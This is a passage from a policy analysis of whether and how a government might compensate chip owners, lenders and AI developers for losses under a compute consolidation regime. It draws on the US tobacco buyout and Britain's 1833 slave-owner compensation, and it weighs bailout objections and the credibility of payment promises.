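Suppose monitoring costs the model campus $0.8 billion and the regime also eliminates the $2.9 billion of profit its owner expects from future chips. Full payment for the existing equipment would then cover only about 22 percent of the owner's $3.7 billion loss, leaving most of its financial reason to resist.

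The gap is wider for AI developers. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was seeking a valuation of $1.33 trillion in its stock-market listing, according to Sky News Arabia. That valuation is almost 20 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it depends mostly on expected growth. Anthropic also rents much of its computing capacity, and payments for those chips would go to their owners.

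The same is true of the whole industry. If consolidation cut share values by $10 trillion to $14 trillion, as in Hepp's stress test for Chicago Booth, paying the full $280 billion would cover only 2 to 3 percent of the fall.

Payments could work much better on lenders, landlords and small owners, who have little claim on the profits of future AI models. A lender that gets back its $1.8 billion from the model campus has no reason to fund a campaign against consolidation. A government might therefore do better to split the opposition by paying these groups than to try to satisfy every shareholder.

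### Offers other than cash

The government could guarantee the income that chips earn from lawful work. If limits on use cut the model campus's income by 20 percent, making up the difference would cost $240 million a year until its customer contract ended. The government could instead buy computing capacity for hospitals or research, so that taxpayers got something in return. It could also give existing owners priority for approved training, such as training medical models, but that would make it harder for new companies to enter the field.

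Hyperscalers with secure sites could house relocated chips under hosting contracts. If 10 percent of the world's capacity moved, hosting fees would come to about $6 billion a year at the rent used earlier. Other chip owners would pay those fees, however, so the contracts would win over hyperscalers at the other owners' expense.

Letting companies deduct the value of surrendered chips from their taxable income would do little for owners that had already deducted the full purchase price. A new deduction of $1 billion would save a profitable US company $210 million in tax but would not help an unprofitable neocloud that owed no tax. A tax credit that the government paid in cash would help both companies.

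Amodei has asked for waivers of antitrust law, which could otherwise prevent AI companies from agreeing on a pace of development (The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). A waiver costs taxpayers nothing directly, but companies could abuse it to keep prices high. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has urged the public to distrust AI companies that seek them, according to Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*.

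None of these offers would avoid the controversy over public money. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call tax relief, looser regulation and protection from competition "covert" bailouts because they help companies without an obvious payment.

### The US tobacco buyout

From 1938 the US government limited how much tobacco farmers could sell, which kept prices high. The right to sell a given amount, called a quota, belonged to particular farms, and many owners rented theirs to other growers. By the early 2000s American tobacco was losing sales to cheaper foreign leaf, but quota owners did not want to give up a valuable asset without compensation.

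Congress ended the tobacco quota system in 2004 by paying $7 per pound of quota to owners and $3 per pound to the growers who used it. Charges on tobacco manufacturers and importers funded the payments, which totaled about $9.6 billion over ten years. A farmer who owned and grew a quota of 10,000 pounds received $100,000, or $10,000 a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, those payments were worth about $61,000 when they began.

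The buyout ended price supports, as intended, and the number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to about 16,000 in 2007, according to the US Census of Agriculture. But recipients could keep growing tobacco, and the farms that remained became larger. Because consolidation would impose a restriction on production rather than remove one, as the buyout did, chip owners would have more reason than tobacco growers to keep fighting after they were paid.

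The politics of the tobacco buyout may be more instructive than its price. Health campaigners wanted to combine the buyout with giving the Food and Drug Administration new powers to regulate tobacco, and the Senate voted for both in July 2004. The final law contained only the buyout, and the agency did not get its powers until 2009. Supporters of chip consolidation could avoid that outcome by putting the payments and the restrictions in one law and making each take effect only if the other does.

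### Britain's payment to slave owners

In 1833 the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire and set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners, roughly 40 percent of a year's government spending. Ministers had first proposed a £15 million loan, but the owners' representatives negotiated a larger grant instead. Officials valued the roughly 800,000 enslaved people at about £45 million, so owners received about 44 percent of that valuation in cash.

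The payment helped get the law through a Parliament in which slave owners had many allies. A large uprising in Jamaica, mass petitions and the electoral reform of 1832 also helped, by weakening the owners' position.

The moral objection is that Parliament paid the slave owners, who had committed the wrong, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Most of the freed people had to keep working unpaid for their former owners, as "apprentices", until 1838. By accepting the owners' claims, Parliament also treated human beings as property. The UK Treasury has said that taxpayers finished repaying the debt that funded the payments only in 2015, so descendants of enslaved people helped to pay it.

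Owning a chip is not a comparable wrong, because a chip is a machine that its owner bought lawfully. But part of the objection still applies. People who believe AI companies have knowingly endangered the public will ask why those companies should get money when the workers and households they put at risk get none. A scheme that also paid displaced workers would partly answer that question, though it would cost more.

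### The case against paying

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* that a bailout has already begun. It cites federal investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centers, and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft. Its leaders wrote that Washington was "insulating the industry from all sorts of risk", according to Common Dreams' *Ocasio-Cortez Says ‘We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout’ of AI Industry* (2025). On this view, compensation would make the public pay a second time for the same data centers. A compensation scheme could reduce this problem by deducting earlier subsidies from each claim.

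In October 2026, House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a non-binding resolution against rescuing AI companies. It rules out emergency lending and capital for insolvent firms and favors aid for workers and retirees. Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Some conservatives also oppose rescues. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) argues that investors judge companies more carefully when they don't expect a rescue. This resembles the earlier point that compensation encourages overinvestment.

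A bailout rescues a company from its own mistakes, while compensation pays for a loss the government imposes, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. The House resolution opposes extra funds for companies facing insolvency because of "acute stress within the artificial intelligence market" (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* (2026)). That wording could apply to a neocloud that a treaty had bankrupted but not to a hyperscaler that remained solvent, although the neocloud would need the money more. Paying only the market value of the chips, and leaving other debts to bankruptcy courts, would keep compensation closer to its purpose.

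Supporters of payment reply that refusing to pay may prevent any agreement. Suppose an agreement is worth $1 trillion to the public and has a 10 percent chance of passing without compensation, so its expected value is $100 billion. If the government offers $100 billion, which it pays only if the agreement passes, the public's net gain from passage is $900 billion. The offer is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of passing above about 11.1 percent.

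The same calculation can favor refusing to pay, because the agreement could be less likely to pass if voters saw the payment as a gift to rich companies. After an election in which data centers were so unpopular, a smaller offer to lenders, workers and small owners might win more votes in Congress than full payment to everyone. People who think consolidation would do more harm than good have no reason to pay for either.

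### Making both promises believable

A promise of compensation weakens opposition only if owners believe it. In the $50 billion example, suppose the government promises to cover 80 percent of the loss, but owners think there is only a 50 percent chance it will pay. Their expected loss is then $30 billion, compared with $10 billion under a reliable promise. A campaign that lowers the chance of the mandate passing by one percentage point is therefore worth $300 million to them instead of $100 million.

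Owners have good reason to doubt that they will be paid, because they have little left to bargain with once they surrender their chips, and a later Congress might refuse to provide the money. A signed contract would protect them better than a political promise. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks that had taken over failing competitors in return for favorable accounting rules, which Congress later changed. But the ruling came seven years after the change, and courts still had to decide how much the government owed. A company with a chip-backed loan would be safer if the government put the money in an independent account before the chips were moved.

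Governments worry that companies will take the money and then campaign for repeal. A ban on lobbying by recipients would face a free-speech challenge in the United States. The government could instead pay in stages and cancel the remaining payments if the law were repealed. If repeal were worth $50 billion to owners still owed $20 billion, losing those payments would reduce their net gain to $30 billion.

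The threat of losing later payments can deter owners from hiding chips, but only if the sum is large enough. At the H100 rent of $2.82 an hour, 1,000 hidden chips would earn about $25 million a year. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance of finding them within the year, hiding them would be profitable on average unless the owner stood to lose about $124 million in unpaid compensation. Withholding that much from a small company could bankrupt it, so the government would need better inspections as well as delayed payments.
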